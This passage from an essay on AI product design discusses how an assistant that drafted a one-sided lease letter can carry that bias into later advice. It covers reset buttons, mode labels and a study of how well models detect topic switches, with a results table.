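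The model wrote the letter to argue one side, not to state its own position, so the product should explain that assignment instead of presenting the advice as a change of mind. A label could read, "You asked for a one-sided letter. This assessment uses the lease and your rent figure, but not the letter." The application has to add this label because a separate adviser's context doesn't mention the letter.

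There appears to be no study of how users' trust changes when an AI product contradicts a letter it wrote for them. Some users might take the contradiction as a sign of honesty, and others as a sign that the product is unreliable. A useful experiment would measure whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Measuring trust alone could favour a biased adviser, since advice that agrees with the letter may seem more dependable.

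### Who starts the reset

A button gives the owner control, but it only helps if the owner knows that the letter can bias the advice. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on writing assistants, suggests that many people leave an available mode unused. In the experiment, 398 people each wrote an essay about the four-day working week. For 107 of them, the assistant began in a tutoring mode, and a second mode that could write text for them became available once their draft contained a position and a supporting argument.

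A banner announced the second mode, but participants had to select it themselves. Of the 98 who unlocked it, only 46 sent it a message. Some may have preferred the tutor, so skipping the second mode was not necessarily a mistake. But a company that offers neutral advice only through a button can't assume that most owners will press it.

The two modes also shared one conversation, so switching modes changed how the assistant replied but removed nothing from its context. An "adviser mode" built this way would change the assistant's role but leave the letter in its context, even if the owner expected the button to give a fresh opinion.

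Owners could also lose track of which mode is on. Someone who wrongly thinks the adviser is active may mistake advocacy for advice. The opposite error is less dangerous, because an owner who asked for a letter would probably notice that it was oddly balanced. Su and colleagues did not report how often participants misread the mode, and no study appears to have measured this for advocacy and advice. Labelling every reply with its mode seems safer than showing the mode once at the top of the window, because the label is still there when the owner scrolls back.

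An automatic switch requires no effort from the owner, but it has to happen at the right moment. Su and colleagues gave another group the second mode at times copied from other participants' sessions. Of the 60 people who received it before submitting their essays, 38 had not yet written a position with a supporting argument, and 16 of those had written nothing. A reset that runs after a fixed number of minutes or messages could be just as badly timed.

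The model could instead offer a reset by asking, "Do you want an assessment that doesn't use the letter?" If the owner doesn't need a reset, declining the offer takes one click, while an automatic reset would remove text the owner still needs. Either way, the software has to detect that the owner has moved from asking for advocacy to asking for advice.

### How well models notice a switch

*Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on a similar problem. The researchers joined the opening of one conversation to the opening of another, so they knew exactly where the subject changed. After each user message, the model had to reply, label the message as a new topic or a continuation, and list the relevant earlier messages.

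Of the joined conversations, 625 consisted of factual questions and 330 came from chats between people playing personas, where the join could change the persona as well as the topic. The table gives results for six of the models. F1 combines missed switches and false alarms, and higher is better. Over-carry is the percentage of switches at which the model listed at least one old message as relevant, although none was.

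| Model | F1, factual | Over-carry, factual | F1, personas | Over-carry, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.3 | 0.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.1 | 0.6 | 70.3 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1 | 0.4 | 71.3 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.5 | 0.2 | 61.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.2 | 44.6 | 81.2 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.2 | 88.2 | 54.8 | 94.5 |

A model could detect a switch and still keep some of the old messages. GPT-4o-mini had the best F1 in the persona chats, yet it kept at least one old message at every switch.

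Sinha and colleagues also tried opening the new topic with a phrase such as "switching gears". In the persona chats, this raised o3's F1 to 86.1 and cut its over-carry to 17.6%. An owner could do the same by writing "on a different note, should I sign it?", but the letter would remain in the context. In another test, the researchers varied the position of the switch from the 2nd to the 20th user message. Most models were worse at detecting later switches, so a reset might fail more often after a long session of revising the letter.

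All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the lease conversation is harder than most of these because the subject stays the same. When the user asks "Should I sign it?", only the purpose of the conversation changes. The researchers report that even o3 sometimes had trouble when a persona or stance changed but the vocabulary didn't.

### Missed and false resets

Suppose a model misses 30% of the owner's switches to advice, and 30% of the resets it makes are mistaken. For every 100 real switches, it would miss 30 and make 30 unnecessary resets. (These rates are invented, but they correspond to an F1 of 70, close to the weaker scores in the table.)

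After a missed reset, the owner gets advice from a model that still has the letter in its context, and the reply may not show that anything went wrong. A false reset is easier to spot, because an instance without the letter can't carry out a request like "make the third paragraph firmer."

A correctly timed reset can still remove too much. In the experiment, the right choice at a switch was always to keep no earlier messages. In the owner's case, the model should keep the lease, the rent figure and the partner's retirement plans, but not the letter. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test partial switches like this one or measure how often models dropped messages they needed, so their figures can't show whether a model would keep the right messages for the owner.

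An application could avoid much of this difficulty by saving the conversation as soon as the user asks for advocacy. A request like "Write a letter to convince my partner" is explicit, so it should be easier to recognise than a later change of purpose. The application could add any facts from the request to the saved conversation and attach a "fresh assessment" button to the finished letter. The user would still have to press the button and add any facts that came up later.
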